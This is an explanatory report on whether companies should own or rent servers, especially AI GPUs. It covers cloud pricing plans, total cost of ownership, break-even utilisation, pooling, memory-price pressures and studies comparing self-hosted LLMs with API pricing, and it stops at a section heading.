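# Owning or Renting Computing Power: Cloud and On-Premises Costs, and Whether Dear Hardware Pushes Companies to Rent

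## What does it mean to own or to rent computing power?

Computing power comes from servers, the computers that run websites, databases, business software and AI models for users elsewhere on a network. A company can buy servers or rent time on someone else's. In "on-premises" computing, a company uses servers it owns, whether they are in its own building or in rented data-centre space. In the public cloud, a provider owns the servers and rents them to many customers by the hour or under contract. The largest providers, called hyperscalers, are chiefly Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips.

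*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) gives the US standards agency's definition of the cloud. Customers share a pool of servers, storage and networks, and can take more or less of it at short notice without dealing with the provider's staff. The provider meters their use. Pooling matters most for cost, because the provider can give the same machine to one customer in the morning and to another at night. Mell and Grance also define a "private cloud", which serves a single organisation and can run on servers that organisation owns, though in everyday use "the cloud" means the public one.

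*Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October 2026 that about 85% of world IT spending was still on-premises. This figure is a rough guide at best, because IT spending covers far more than servers and Jassy has an interest in making the untapped market look large.

### What a server consists of

A server's processor, or CPU, carries out a program's instructions. AI servers add chips that do many simple calculations at once, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which Nvidia designs. Memory holds the data that a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. The ordinary kind is DRAM. AI chips use HBM, which is DRAM stacked in layers and takes more factory capacity per gigabyte to make than ordinary DRAM. Storage, on flash drives or hard disks, keeps data permanently, and network cards, cables and switches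 connect each server to the others.

Memory has become the most expensive of these parts in an ordinary server. SHI's *Memory now accounts for 59% of server costs*, a reseller's page that cites research by the consultancy Gartner, puts memory's share of the parts bill at 39% in 2015 and 59% in 2026. Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* (2026), an analyst firm's estimate from February, puts it at 65–70%, up from 45–48% a year earlier. The gap is unsurprising, since one server may hold many times as much memory as another. If memory makes up 60% of the parts bill, a doubling of memory prices raises the whole bill by 60%.

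The same jump in memory prices raises the price of an AI rack proportionally less than the price of an ordinary business server. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. But a buyer of AI chips pays far more than the components cost, because Nvidia's profit margin is very large. Creative Strategies put memory at only about 15–18% of the full cost of a rack of Nvidia's VR200 systems.

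### From owning the building to paying per token

Several arrangements fall between full ownership and full rental. They differ in who buys the hardware, who pays for it while it sits idle, and who bears the loss when its value falls.

| Arrangement | Who buys the hardware | Who bears the idle time | Who bears the loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers, own building | The company | The company | The company |
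| Own servers, colocation | The company | The company | The company |
| Leased servers | A leasing firm | The company | The company during the lease; usually the leasing firm afterwards |
| Dedicated cloud server | The cloud provider | The company, for as long as it holds the server | The provider, less whatever a long contract covers |
| Shared cloud server | The cloud provider | The provider, once the customer switches off | The provider, less whatever a long contract covers |
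| Payment per token | The AI company or its cloud provider | The AI company or its cloud provider | The AI company or its cloud provider |

Besides the machines, a company with its own data centre has to pay for the building, power supply and cooling, which last much longer. On Amazon's earnings call of 29 April 2026, Jassy put the useful life of a data centre at 30 years or more and that of chips, servers and network gear at five to six years (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A firm that builds its own data centre is betting that it will still need the space after replacing its servers several times.

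Colocation avoids that bet because the company buys its servers but rents space, power and cooling from a data-centre operator. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, estimated that an ordinary server in colocation cost $301 a month in capital and $220 in hosting, while a GPU server cost $7,025 and $1,871. Hosting was about 42% of the total for the ordinary server and 21% for the GPU server. The prices are three years old, but they show that a firm with a mediocre building can still compete in AI chips because most of the cost is hardware.

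Under a lease, a finance company buys the servers and the user pays a fixed monthly sum, however busy the servers are, for a set term, typically several years. If the user returns the servers at the end of the term, the finance company bears the risk that they resell for less than it expected. If the contract obliges the user to buy them, the lease is closer to a loan.

Cloud providers also rent out whole physical machines, which AWS calls Dedicated Hosts. Companies use them to meet security rules or to keep using software licences tied to a particular machine. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host pricing and billing*, the customer pays for every second it holds the host, however many virtual servers it runs on it. (EC2, short for Elastic Compute Cloud, is Amazon's main server-rental service.) The customer can stop paying by handing the host back, and Amazon then bears the cost of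 any idle time.

More often the customer rents a virtual server, which is part of a physical machine that other companies may also be using. Software divides the machine, so a customer can rent two processor cores for an afternoon without anyone installing hardware. When customers switch off their virtual servers, the provider bears the cost of the idle capacity, and it sets its prices to cover that.

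Paying per token is the arrangement furthest from ownership. A token is a unit of text, often shorter than a word. An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model and charges for the text that goes in and comes out, so a customer who sends nothing pays nothing. The AI company may itself rent computing power on a very large scale. On the April call, Jassy mentioned a new agreement with Anthropic worth over $100 billion. A price per token can therefore include two layers of rent, and the cost of idle time falls on whichever firm has promised to pay for the chips whether or not they are used.

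### On demand, reserved and spot

A cloud bill depends on both the form of rental and the payment plan. AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* lists seven plans, most of them variations on three.

On-demand customers pay by the second for the servers they start, with no commitment. This plan costs the most per hour and is closest to the textbook idea of the cloud.

Customers who reserve servers commit to one or three years in exchange for a discount of up to 72%, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2*. They can pay all of the price upfront (for the largest discount), part of it, or none, and pay any remainder monthly. A Savings Plan, which AWS now recommends instead, works similarly, but the customer commits to spending a set amount per hour and can change the type of server.

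Spot customers rent spare capacity at a steep discount, which AWS advertises as up to 90% on some servers, but AWS can take the capacity back. AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices* gives the notice period as two minutes. Spot suits work that can stop and resume, such as processing a large batch of images, but it's a poor choice for a shop's payment system. According to AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions*, the supply depends on how many servers other customers leave unused, so there is less to rent when capacity is short.

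A three-year reservation is more like owning a server than renting one on demand. If a server costs $1 an hour on demand and the reservation gets the full 72% discount, the customer owes about $7,360 over three years, whether or not the server runs. The same money buys roughly ten months of continuous use on demand. Anyone who needs the server for less time than that has wasted money on the reservation, just as an owner wastes money on a machine that nobody uses. Comparing buying with renting involves similar arithmetic, with power, staff and resale value added. The customer also bears part of the server's loss of value, because the old rate applies until the end of the term even if cheaper servers appear in the second year. If rental prices rise, the customer benefits from keeping the old rate. AWS also runs a second-hand market where customers can sell the unused part of some reservations.

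The customer doesn't own the machine. An owner can run a server into a fourth, fifth or sixth year for little more than the cost of power and upkeep, or sell it. When a reservation ends, the customer has nothing left to use or sell, but during the reservation the provider repairs broken hardware and supplies the electricity.

Renting AI chips resembles owning them even more closely. Jassy told investors in July 2026 that customers usually contract for AI capacity for at least five years, and that servers and network equipment earn back their cost in under three, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026). He put the equipment's life at five to six years. Such a contract is legally a rental because Amazon keeps title to the chips, but calling it "renting" is somewhat misleading economically, since the customer bears the cost of idle time and lost value for nearly the chips' whole life.

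### Capital and operating spending

Accountants instead divide spending into capital and operating spending. Capital spending buys something that lasts for years, and the company spreads its cost over that time. A company that buys a $50,000 server with a five-year life pays the full price at once but reduces its reported profit by $10,000 a year. Operating spending covers what the company uses up as it goes, such as electricity, labor and most cloud services, and it reduces profit in the period when the company uses them.

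Managers often care about the distinction because a large purchase may need a loan or the board's approval, while a monthly bill may need only a department's budget. But the distinction is a poor guide to risk or total cost. A company that pays upfront for a three-year reservation spends its cash as early as a buyer does, even though it records the expense month by month. Jassy said in October that companies moving to the cloud should see both less capital spending and lower operating costs, according to Millward. Renting reduces capital spending almost by definition, but rent is itself an operating cost, so total operating costs fall only if the rent is less than the savings on power, space, repairs and staff.

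Renting computing power moves the capital spending, and the wait for a return on it, from the customer to the provider. Amazon's cash capital spending was $43.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mostly for AWS and AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the April call that AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings and equipment six to 24 months before it starts to bill customers.

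### Jassy's "further impetus"

On the same call, Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, asked Jassy about the rising price of memory and storage. Jassy answered that the cost of memory had "skyrocketed" and that the industry could not make enough of it. He called the change in price and supply "a further impetus pushing companies who have on-premises infrastructure into the cloud", because suppliers were putting their very largest customers first, and cloud providers are among the largest. He also described talks with enterprises whose plans to move had been slow for months but had now sped up because AWS had more supply than others. Jassy, whose company sells the cloud services they would be moving to, did not say how many enterprises these were or how much computing they had moved.

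The remark can support three separate claims, and they need different evidence.

One possibility is that renting has become cheaper compared with buying. This can happen even if rental prices rise, as long as purchase prices rise faster. Purchase prices have risen. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that, amid the memory shortage, makers of AI servers were adding up to 45% to prices months after customers had signed contracts. But cloud providers buy memory too. Amazon added $20 billion to its planned capital spending for 2026 because components had become more expensive, and AWS raised the price of reserving Nvidia GPUs by about 20% from July, its second increase of the year, according to The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites*. Whether renting has become relatively cheaper depends on how much of their extra cost the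 providers pass on to customers. Jassy did not claim in his April answer that it had.

Companies may also rent because they cannot get the hardware at all, or not in time. AMD's *Cloud* (2026), a July article by a chip maker that supplies the cloud providers, describes delivery times for standard server memory as unpredictable for many customers. A company that needs servers in March but cannot get them until October may rent at almost any price. But cloud capacity is now scarce too, and a shortage that affects buyers and renters alike gives companies no reason to switch. In 2011, Mell and Grance wrote that cloud capacity often appears unlimited to the customer. By November 2026, AWS had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027, and users of AWS and other providers reported trouble getting even ordinary servers on demand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through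 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

The claim closest to Jassy's words is that suppliers serve large buyers first. If so, who gets memory first matters more than how much there is in total. A mid-sized company might then move to the cloud, even though renting costs it more over five years, because the cloud provider has servers and the company's usual supplier does not. Evidence for this would have to be about supply, such as delivery times for small and large buyers of the same part, or the share of output that memory makers have promised to a few customers. Priority in supply would also last longer than a cost advantage, because cheaper memory could undo that advantage within a year or two, whereas a supply contract holds for its full term.

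## When is owning a server cheaper than renting one?

A company that owns a server pays for it whether or not it is in use, while one that rents on demand pays only for the hours it uses. Owning therefore tends to be cheaper if the server is busy most of the time, and renting if it is mostly idle. To find the break-even point, a company needs to compare the hourly cost of owning the server, averaged over all hours including idle ones, with the hourly price of renting a similar one.

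### What an hour of ownership costs

The total cost of ownership is everything a server costs its owner over its life, minus its resale value. The *AI Cloud TCO Model*, a costing tool from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, includes the purchase price, electricity, colocation, maintenance contracts, repairs, tax and the cost of capital, as well as the resale value.

Leaving something out can change the answer. Armbrust, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Above the Clouds*, compared hardware prices in 2008 with Amazon's rents. Processing power that cost $1 to buy cost $2.56 to rent. But power, cooling and the building roughly doubled the owner's cost, to $2, which made renting only 28% more expensive. (Their laboratory, at the University of California, Berkeley, had funding from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, among others.)

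Most of the costs are yearly bills, but the buyer pays the purchase price all at once. Dividing the price by the years of use ignores the cost of money. A company that spends $400,000 on a server either pays interest on a loan or gives up the return it could have earned on the cash. The usual solution is the formula for a mortgage with equal payments:

Yearly payment = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

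Here n is the number of years and r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that the company's lenders and shareholders require. A buyer that expects to resell the server first subtracts the present value of the resale price from the purchase price.

In an example with illustrative round numbers, a company buys a server with eight GPUs for $400,000, keeps it for five years and gets nothing for it at the end. At a cost of capital of 8%, the purchase costs about $100,200 a year, of which $80,000 repays the price and the rest is the cost of capital. Power, space, repairs and staff add $60,000 a year, for a total of about $160,200. The eight GPUs are available for a combined 70,080 hours a year (8 × 8,760), so each available GPU-hour costs $2.29. A longer life or some resale value would lower that figure.

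Patel and Nishball calculated a lower cost in 2023, $1.525 an hour for Nvidia's H100, even though they assumed a mediocre data-centre operator that borrowed at 13%. Much of the difference is in running costs. Their hosting bill comes to about $22,500 a year, compared with $60,000 here, which allows for a company that runs a few servers as a sideline. The example server would cost $1.75 per GPU-hour with only their hosting bill substituted, or $2.48 with only their interest rate.

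### Break-even utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its available hours in which a server does useful work. Dividing the cost of an available hour by utilisation gives the cost of a useful one. If the example server is always busy, a useful GPU-hour costs $2.29. If it is busy half the time, a useful GPU-hour costs $4.57, because the company also pays for an idle hour for every busy one. If the company uses it only 50 hours a week, roughly office hours, the cost rises to $7.68.

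Suppose the company could instead rent a similar GPU on demand for $4.00 an hour. The two costs are equal at the break-even utilisation:

Break-even utilisation = owned cost per available hour ÷ rental price per hour

In the example, the break-even point is $2.29 ÷ $4.00, or 57% utilization, which is about 96 hours a week. Above that, owning is cheaper. The rental premium is the inverse, $4.00 ÷ $2.29, or 1.75, so a renter pays 75% more per hour than the owner of a server that is always busy. The renter still spends less overall if they use the server for less than about 96 hours a week.

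Armbrust and colleagues reach the same rule by comparing profits. In their version, renting is at least as good as owning when

user-hours in the cloud × (revenue − cloud cost) ≥ user-hours on own servers × (revenue − own cost ÷ utilisation)

with revenue and both costs measured per user-hour. If the company serves the same customers either way, revenue drops out and only the break-even rule is left. If its own servers can't cope and it turns customers away, it also loses revenue, which the simple rule ignores. In one of their examples, a site with room for 400,000 users attracts 500,000 in its first hour. If one in ten of those who get poor service never comes back, the site loses 10,000 regular users in that hour.

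### Which hours and which rent?

For the break-even rule, utilisation means the share of hours in which the company would otherwise be paying rent. Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates of 5% to 20% for servers in data centres at the time, but such figures often measure how hard the processor is working, so they can make renting look better than it is. A rented server costs as much per hour at 15% load as at full load. A database server that must be on day and night therefore counts as fully used, even if it has little to do at 3 a.m., unless the company could rent a smaller machine for the quiet hours.

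Servers need spare capacity for busy moments because response times grow very long as a server approaches full load. Armbrust and colleagues therefore put the usable share of a data centre's capacity at 60–80%. They argue that a cloud provider can build this overhead into its price. That is true when customers pay per token, but a customer who rents whole virtual servers needs spare capacity on them too. For such a customer, spare capacity raises the cost of both owning and renting, so it makes little difference to the choice.

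The choice of rental price can matter more than any of this. The example's $4.00 an hour falls between the median posted prices in August for two of Nvidia's older chips, which Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for rented computing power, gives as $3.38 for the H100 and $4.47 for the H200. The newer B200 was $6.22. Posted prices can be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price of an H100 in mid-October at $3.53, against $2.74 in an index of completed rentals from neoclouds. The two measures draw on different data, so the gap isn't purely a discount. Still, if an owner's cost is $2.29 an hour, break-even utilisation is 65% at a rent of $3.53 and 83% at $2.74.

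Rents also vary with the length of the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes price indices for on-demand rental and for contracts of one month to five years. A long contract charges for idle hours too, so the break-even rule doesn't apply, and the company can compare the contract price directly with the $2.29 hourly cost of owning. At $2.75 an hour for five years, renting the example server would cost more than owning it at any level of use.

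### Staff and tax

Staff costs can determine whether owning is cheaper than renting for a company with few servers. Suppose $20,000 of the $60,000 in running costs pays for the server's share of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year and looks after ten such servers. In the table, only the number of servers changes.

| Servers per engineer | Staff cost per server, per year | Cost per available GPU-hour | Break-even utilisation at $4.00 rent |
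|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $4.85 | None: renting is always cheaper |
| 2 | $100,000 | $3.43 | 86% |
| 5 | $40,000 | $2.57 | 64% |
| 10 | $20,000 | $2.29 | 57% |
| 100 | $2,000 | $2.03 | 51% |

Most of the saving comes with the first ten servers. Going from ten to a hundred lowers the break-even point by only six percentage points.

Very large operators save even more on staff, but for AI servers the extra saving is tiny. Armbrust and colleagues report that in 2006 one administrator managed about 140 servers in a medium-sized data centre and more than 1,000 in a very large one. At $200,000 a year per administrator, staff would cost about $1,430 a year per server in the medium-sized centre and less than $200 in the very large one. The difference would be a large part of the total cost of an ordinary server, such as the $2,100 one in their paper, but spread over the 70,080 GPU-hours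 in the AI server example, it is less than two cents per GPU-hour.

The comparison should include only the staff costs that renting would remove. As Armbrust and colleagues note, a company that rents virtual servers may still have to do much of the software upkeep, such as upgrades and security patches. A firm with a single server will rarely hire an engineer for it. More likely, someone with another job spends a few hours a week on it. That costs much less than the figure in the first row of the table, though the firm may never count those hours, and repairs have to wait when that person is on holiday.

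Tax makes a smaller difference. A company can usually deduct rent from its taxable profit as it pays it, but in many tax systems it has to spread the deduction for a server's price over several years, and later deductions are worth less. Suppose the tax rate is 25% and the 8% cost of capital is after tax. If the owner deducts $80,000 a year for five years, the break-even utilisation rises from 57% to about 60%. If the owner can deduct the whole $400,000 at once, as US law now allows for most equipment, it stays at 57%. An immediate write-off removes a disadvantage of owning, but it isn't a subsidy as long as the company pays for the server with its own after-tax money.

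A loss-making start-up can't use the write-off straight away because it has no profit to deduct it from. A profitable cloud provider that buys the same server can, and competition may force it to pass on some of the benefit in lower rents.

### Uneven demand

So far the company has had one server that is either busy or idle. Most companies have many, and need more of them at some hours than at others. Weinman (2016), in *Cloudonomics*, gives a simple test for this case. Someone who owns enough servers for the busiest hour pays for the peak all the time. Someone who rents everything pays only for average use, but at a higher hourly price. Renting everything is therefore cheaper when

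peak demand ÷ average demand > rental premium

Weinman gives the example of a car that costs $10 a day to own and $45 a day to rent, a premium of 4.5. Renting is still cheaper for someone who needs a car only two days a year. O'Reilly's *If Clouds Are More Expensive*, an extract from Weinman's book, uses a car that costs 20 times as much to rent as to own. Even then, renting is cheaper for a driver who needs the car one day a month, because the ratio of peak to average demand is 30, which is higher than the premium.

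Armbrust and colleagues describe a service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. An owner would pay for 12,000 server-hours a day and use 7,200. The ratio of peak to average is 1.67, slightly below the premium of 1.75 in the example above. If the servers were GPUs at the example's prices, owning 500 would be slightly cheaper, at about $27,400 a day, than renting them as needed, at $28,800. Armbrust and colleagues put the ratio at between 2 and 10 for many services, and at those ratios renting everything would be cheaper than owning enough for the peak.

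But a company can own some servers and rent others. Weinman's more useful rule applies to each layer of demand separately. The company should own a server if the share of time it would be busy exceeds 1 divided by the rental premium, and rent it otherwise. With a premium of 1.75, the threshold is 57%, which is again the break-even utilisation.

If demand in the noon-and-midnight case rises and falls at a steady rate, the first 100 GPUs are busy all day and the 500th is busy only for a moment at noon. The 271st is busy 57% of the time, so the company should own about 271 and rent the rest as needed.

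| Plan | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Own 500 GPUs | $27,400 |
| Rent everything | $28,800 |
| Own 271 GPUs, rent the rest by the hour | $21,200 |

The mixed plan costs 23% less than owning enough GPUs to meet peak demand, even though the company rents only 22% of its GPU-hours. Its own GPUs are busy about 86% of the time because rented ones handle the peaks.

In practice the saving will be smaller. A mixed system needs a fast connection between the company's servers and the provider's, and Weinman warns that the calculation changes completely if the system needs a fixed $20 million network to work. Some work is also hard to split between two sites, especially when it uses a lot of data. The plan also depends on finding 229 GPUs to rent at noon for $4.00 each, and the provider may have none left if other companies are busy then too.

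### Why a provider can run its servers fuller

Because its customers' busy hours don't all coincide, a provider needs less spare capacity per customer than they would need on their own.

Suppose a customer needs 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far demand typically strays from its average) of 50. To be reasonably safe, the customer keeps two standard deviations, or 100 extra servers, in reserve. If demand follows a bell curve, that is enough about 98% of the time. The customer therefore owns 200 servers and uses 100 on average, a utilisation of 50%.

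If a provider serves 100 such customers whose demands are independent, their total demand averages 10,000 servers. The standard deviation of that total is 50 × √100, or 500 servers. It grows only with the square root of the number of customers because one customer's busy hour often falls in another's quiet one. With two standard deviations in reserve, the provider needs 11,000 servers and on average uses 10,000 ÷ 11,000, or 91%, of them.

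Real customers are rarely independent, since people tend to work and shop at similar times. If each pair of customers has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation for n customers is

50 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With 100 customers and a correlation of 0.25, this is about 2,540. The provider then needs a reserve of about 5,070 servers, and its utilisation drops to 66%. The table uses the example's cost of $2.29 per available GPU-hour for each case.

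| Who holds the reserve | Utilisation | Cost per useful GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One customer | 50% | $4.57 |
| Provider with 100 independent customers | 91% | $2.51 |
| Provider with 100 customers, correlation 0.25 | 66% | $3.45 |

At a rent of $4.00, the customer saves 57 cents per useful hour and the provider makes a profit even in the correlated case, although the provider paid as much for its hardware as the customer would have. A high rental premium therefore doesn't show that a provider is overcharging, since part of it may pay for the reserve.

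A provider doesn't need to be enormous to get most of the benefit of pooling. Weinman calculates that pooling 100 independent workloads comes within 10% of what an infinitely large pool could achieve, and pooling 400 comes within 5%. Size helps even less when customers' demands are correlated. With a correlation of 0.25, 100 customers bring utilisation to 66%, and adding more can never raise it above 67%. If all customers peak at exactly the same moment, pooling saves nothing. A large company with many departments can also do much of this pooling on its own servers.

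*Usage patterns and the economics of the public cloud* (2017) reports on four months of use in one cloud region. It suggests that two price bands, with the off-peak hours set in advance, would capture most of the possible gain in efficiency, even if usage patterns changed. That could work only if the region's busy hours were predictable, which suggests that many customers are busy at the same time. The case in which customers' demand is independent is therefore probably too generous to providers, though one region in the 2010s is weak evidence for AI computing today.

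The long contracts that are usual for AI chips allow little or no pooling, because a provider can't rent a chip to someone else at night if one customer has reserved it for years. The customer might do some pooling itself. An AI company that rents chips for five years and sells tokens to millions of users can run one user's requests while another is inactive.

### When the future is uncertain

All these calculations treat future demand and prices as known. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued that a firm should be slower to make a purchase it can't easily reverse if it could learn something useful by waiting. The chance to wait is worth money, much as a financial option is, and the firm gives it up when it buys. Owning therefore has to save enough to make up for the value of that chance.

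A good second-hand market makes buying a server much less risky when the project it serves might be cancelled. Suppose a project would keep the example server 90% busy for five years, but the company may cancel it after one year. Buying now saves about $92,000 in the first year compared with renting, but if the company cancels, it still has $332,000 of the purchase price to recover and no use for the server. If the server has no resale value and the chance of cancellation is above 28%, the company does better to rent for the first year and buy only if the project continues. If it could sell the year-old server for $200,000, that threshold would rise to 70%.

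Changes in hardware prices also affect this choice. If prices were sure to rise 30% over the coming year and the server had no resale value, the threshold would rise from 28% to 44%, because a company that waits to buy pays more for its server. If prices were sure to fall 30%, renting for the first year would be slightly cheaper even if nobody could cancel the project.

In 2009 Armbrust and colleagues assumed that hardware would get cheaper, and listed that as a reason to rent. They also argued that elasticity, the ability to add or drop servers within minutes, moves the risk of a wrong forecast from the customer to the provider. Their example is Animoto, whose demand rose from 50 servers to 3,500 in the three days after it launched on Facebook, faster than any buyer could have installed them. If demand falls instead, a company that planned to write off a $2,100 server over three years but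 scraps it after one loses $1,400.

A company that rents on short terms takes on a different risk, because the rent can rise. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item, cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that the spot price of renting a B200 rose by 28% between May and November 2026. Prices rose by 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. A company that had bought its chips in April avoided these increases. If the $4.00 rent in the example rose by 28%, to $5.12, the break-even utilisation for an existing owner would fall from 57% to 45%. An owner also still has computing power if there is none left to rent, a real possibility while cloud capacity is scarce.

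Long contracts protect against both risks, and often at a lower price. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what AI data centres earn under contracts of different lengths. Commitments of three to six months at CoreWeave bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, while five-year contracts elsewhere bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Customers with short contracts therefore pay roughly two to four times as much per megawatt. Flexibility doesn't account for the whole difference, because the contracts involve different providers and customers, and some of the figures measure a megawatt differently. Still, the difference is large enough to matter when a company chooses which rental price to compare with the cost of owning.

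Committing to a long rental contract doesn't always earn a discount. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Silicon Data found that long contracts can cost more than on-demand rental, because some companies worry enough about future capacity to pay extra to secure it. Owning the chips would also protect them against a shortage.

The insurance can turn out to be unnecessary. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described an oversupply that had built up within weeks. This is compatible with the rise since May, because rents can fall from a high level and still be well above where they were in spring. Soon afterwards, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who suspected that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use. These companies had rented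 on long terms, so they had given up the option to wait, as buyers do. An owner with too many servers could at least sell them, while a tenant has to find someone to take over the hours at the going rent.

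## What do published cost comparisons find?

Published estimates of how long AI hardware takes to pay for itself run from nine days to almost six years. Much of that range arises because some estimates compare the cost of owning a server with the rent for a similar one, while others compare it with the price an AI company charges for tokens, which covers much more than hardware.

### Owning a server or paying per token

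Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, asked when a company should run an open model, which anyone can download, instead of paying a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic for tokens. Customers buy those tokens through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the provider's model. The break-even point in this study is a length of time:

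Break-even months = price of the GPUs ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity bill)

The API bill is what the company would pay for all the tokens its own GPUs could produce in office hours. Pan and colleagues put office hours at 160 a month, but their token totals correspond to 176. The table includes five of their nine models. The A100 is an older data-centre GPU from Nvidia, and the RTX 5090 is a consumer graphics card.

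| Open model | GPUs | Price | Tokens a month | Months to break even with GPT-5 | With Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 (large) | 16 A100s | $240,000 | 507 million | 69.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (large) | 4 A100s | $60,000 | 253 million | 34.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B (medium) | 2 A100s | $30,000 | 139 million | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (medium) | 1 A100 | $15,000 | 120 million | 17.8 | 2.3 |
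| EXAONE 4.0 32B (small) | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 127 million | 2.3 | 0.3 |

In every row, the choice of API changes the result about eightfold, although the hardware stays the same. Pan and colleagues count only the cost of GPUs and electricity. Their $240,000 for Kimi-K2 covers sixteen GPUs at $15,000 each, but not servers, networking or staff.

The table's figures also hold only if the company needs every token its GPUs can produce. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and say these firms can break even within three months. But the figures for EXAONE are based on 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, the GPT-5 bill would be about $71 a month, and the $2,000 card would take more than two years to pay off. At 50 million tokens a month, which Pan and colleagues treat as extremely high volume, Kimi-K2's GPUs would take more than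 50 years to pay off against GPT-5.

The comparison changes both who owns the hardware and which model runs on it, because the owner runs an open model while the API customer gets a closed one. A company that is happy with the open model can usually buy access to it through an API too, often for much less.

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compares the cost of running six open models on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs with API prices for the same models. The API cost 2.0 to 25.6 times as much. The last column below is the server's monthly cost, about $16,900, divided by the API price.

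| Model | API price per million tokens | Cost on owned server | API cost ÷ owned cost | Tokens a month to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 25.6 | 4.7 billion |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 | 20.0 | 4.7 billion |
| Qwen3-235B | $2.15 | $0.162 | 13.6 | 7.9 billion |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 4.5 | 56 billion |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 2.8 | 32 billion |
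| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 2.0 | 46 billion |

The owned costs assume that the server runs at full speed day and night for five years. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that an API may be cheaper when use is low or uneven. Even in the most favourable case, the owner needs about a hundred times the volume that Pan and colleagues call extremely high. Wani and both co-authors work for Lenovo, which sells such servers. Their five-year cost of $1.013 million matches the figure in Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud* (2026), which leaves out staff, software and interest.

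An API price differs from a hardware rent because it also has to cover the seller's software, staff, idle capacity and profit, and perhaps the cost of developing the model. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-32B are similar in size and cost almost the same to run, but Qwen3.6-27B's API price is seven times as high. How sellers price the two models accounts for nearly all of the gap between 20.0 and 2.8.

A company can also rent the server and run the model itself. AWS charged $142.42 an hour on demand for eight B300s, according to Lenovo. At full speed, that comes to about $0.89 per million tokens for Qwen3.5-397B, a quarter of the API price, so a company could get much of the saving without owning the server. For Gemma 4 31B, it comes to $1.20, more than three times the API price. The firms that sell Gemma's tokens presumably pay far less for hardware than AWS's on-demand price, or use it more efficiently.

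At small volumes, a cheap API often costs less than a GPU. *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) describes a system that sends 200 queries an hour to a model that interprets images. A GPU would cost less than OpenAI's GPT-4o above 8 queries an hour, but less than an API for an open model only above 309. The open model's API, at $29 a month, is therefore the cheapest of the three for the company.

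### One programmer, two months

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured real work at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. A programmer used Anthropic's Claude Opus through an API for 28 days, then spent the next 28 days using GLM, an open model, on four B200 GPUs in the company's own cluster.

Claude cost $9,774, including $989 for the programmer's time fixing faulty code. GLM made more mistakes, and 75% of its code changes were repairs, compared with 46% for Claude. Including repair time, power and upkeep, GLM cost $14,051, or 44% more than Claude, if the four GPUs served only this programmer. If the programmer paid for only 160 of the month's 672 hours and colleagues paid for the rest, GLM cost $5,859, or 40% less than Claude. That saving disappears if the programmer's share rises above about 405 hours, or if Anthropic discounts its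 list prices by about 45%.

Caching cut the month's API bill from about $77,000 to $8,785. A coding assistant sends much of the same text with every request, and Anthropic charges 90% less for text that its servers have recently processed. A study that multiplies tokens by the standard price could make the API look almost nine times as expensive as it is for this kind of work. Standard prices have also fallen. The newer Claude Opus cost a third as much per token as the older version in Pan and colleagues' table. The new price raises Kimi-K2's break-even time from 8.7 months to about 26.

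The study covers only one programmer, who was also the paper's first author, and the tasks and coding software differed between the two months. It also provides less evidence about ownership than its title suggests, because Peng and colleagues priced the company's GPUs at a market rent of $4.00 an hour each.

Their figures suggest that the saving came from switching models. Providers sold GLM through APIs for $1.40 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $4.40 per million output tokens (the text that comes back). At those prices, the second month's tokens would have cost about $1,280, even with no discount for repeated text. The programmer's share of the GPUs cost twice as much, $2,560, before power and upkeep.

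### Owning a server or renting one

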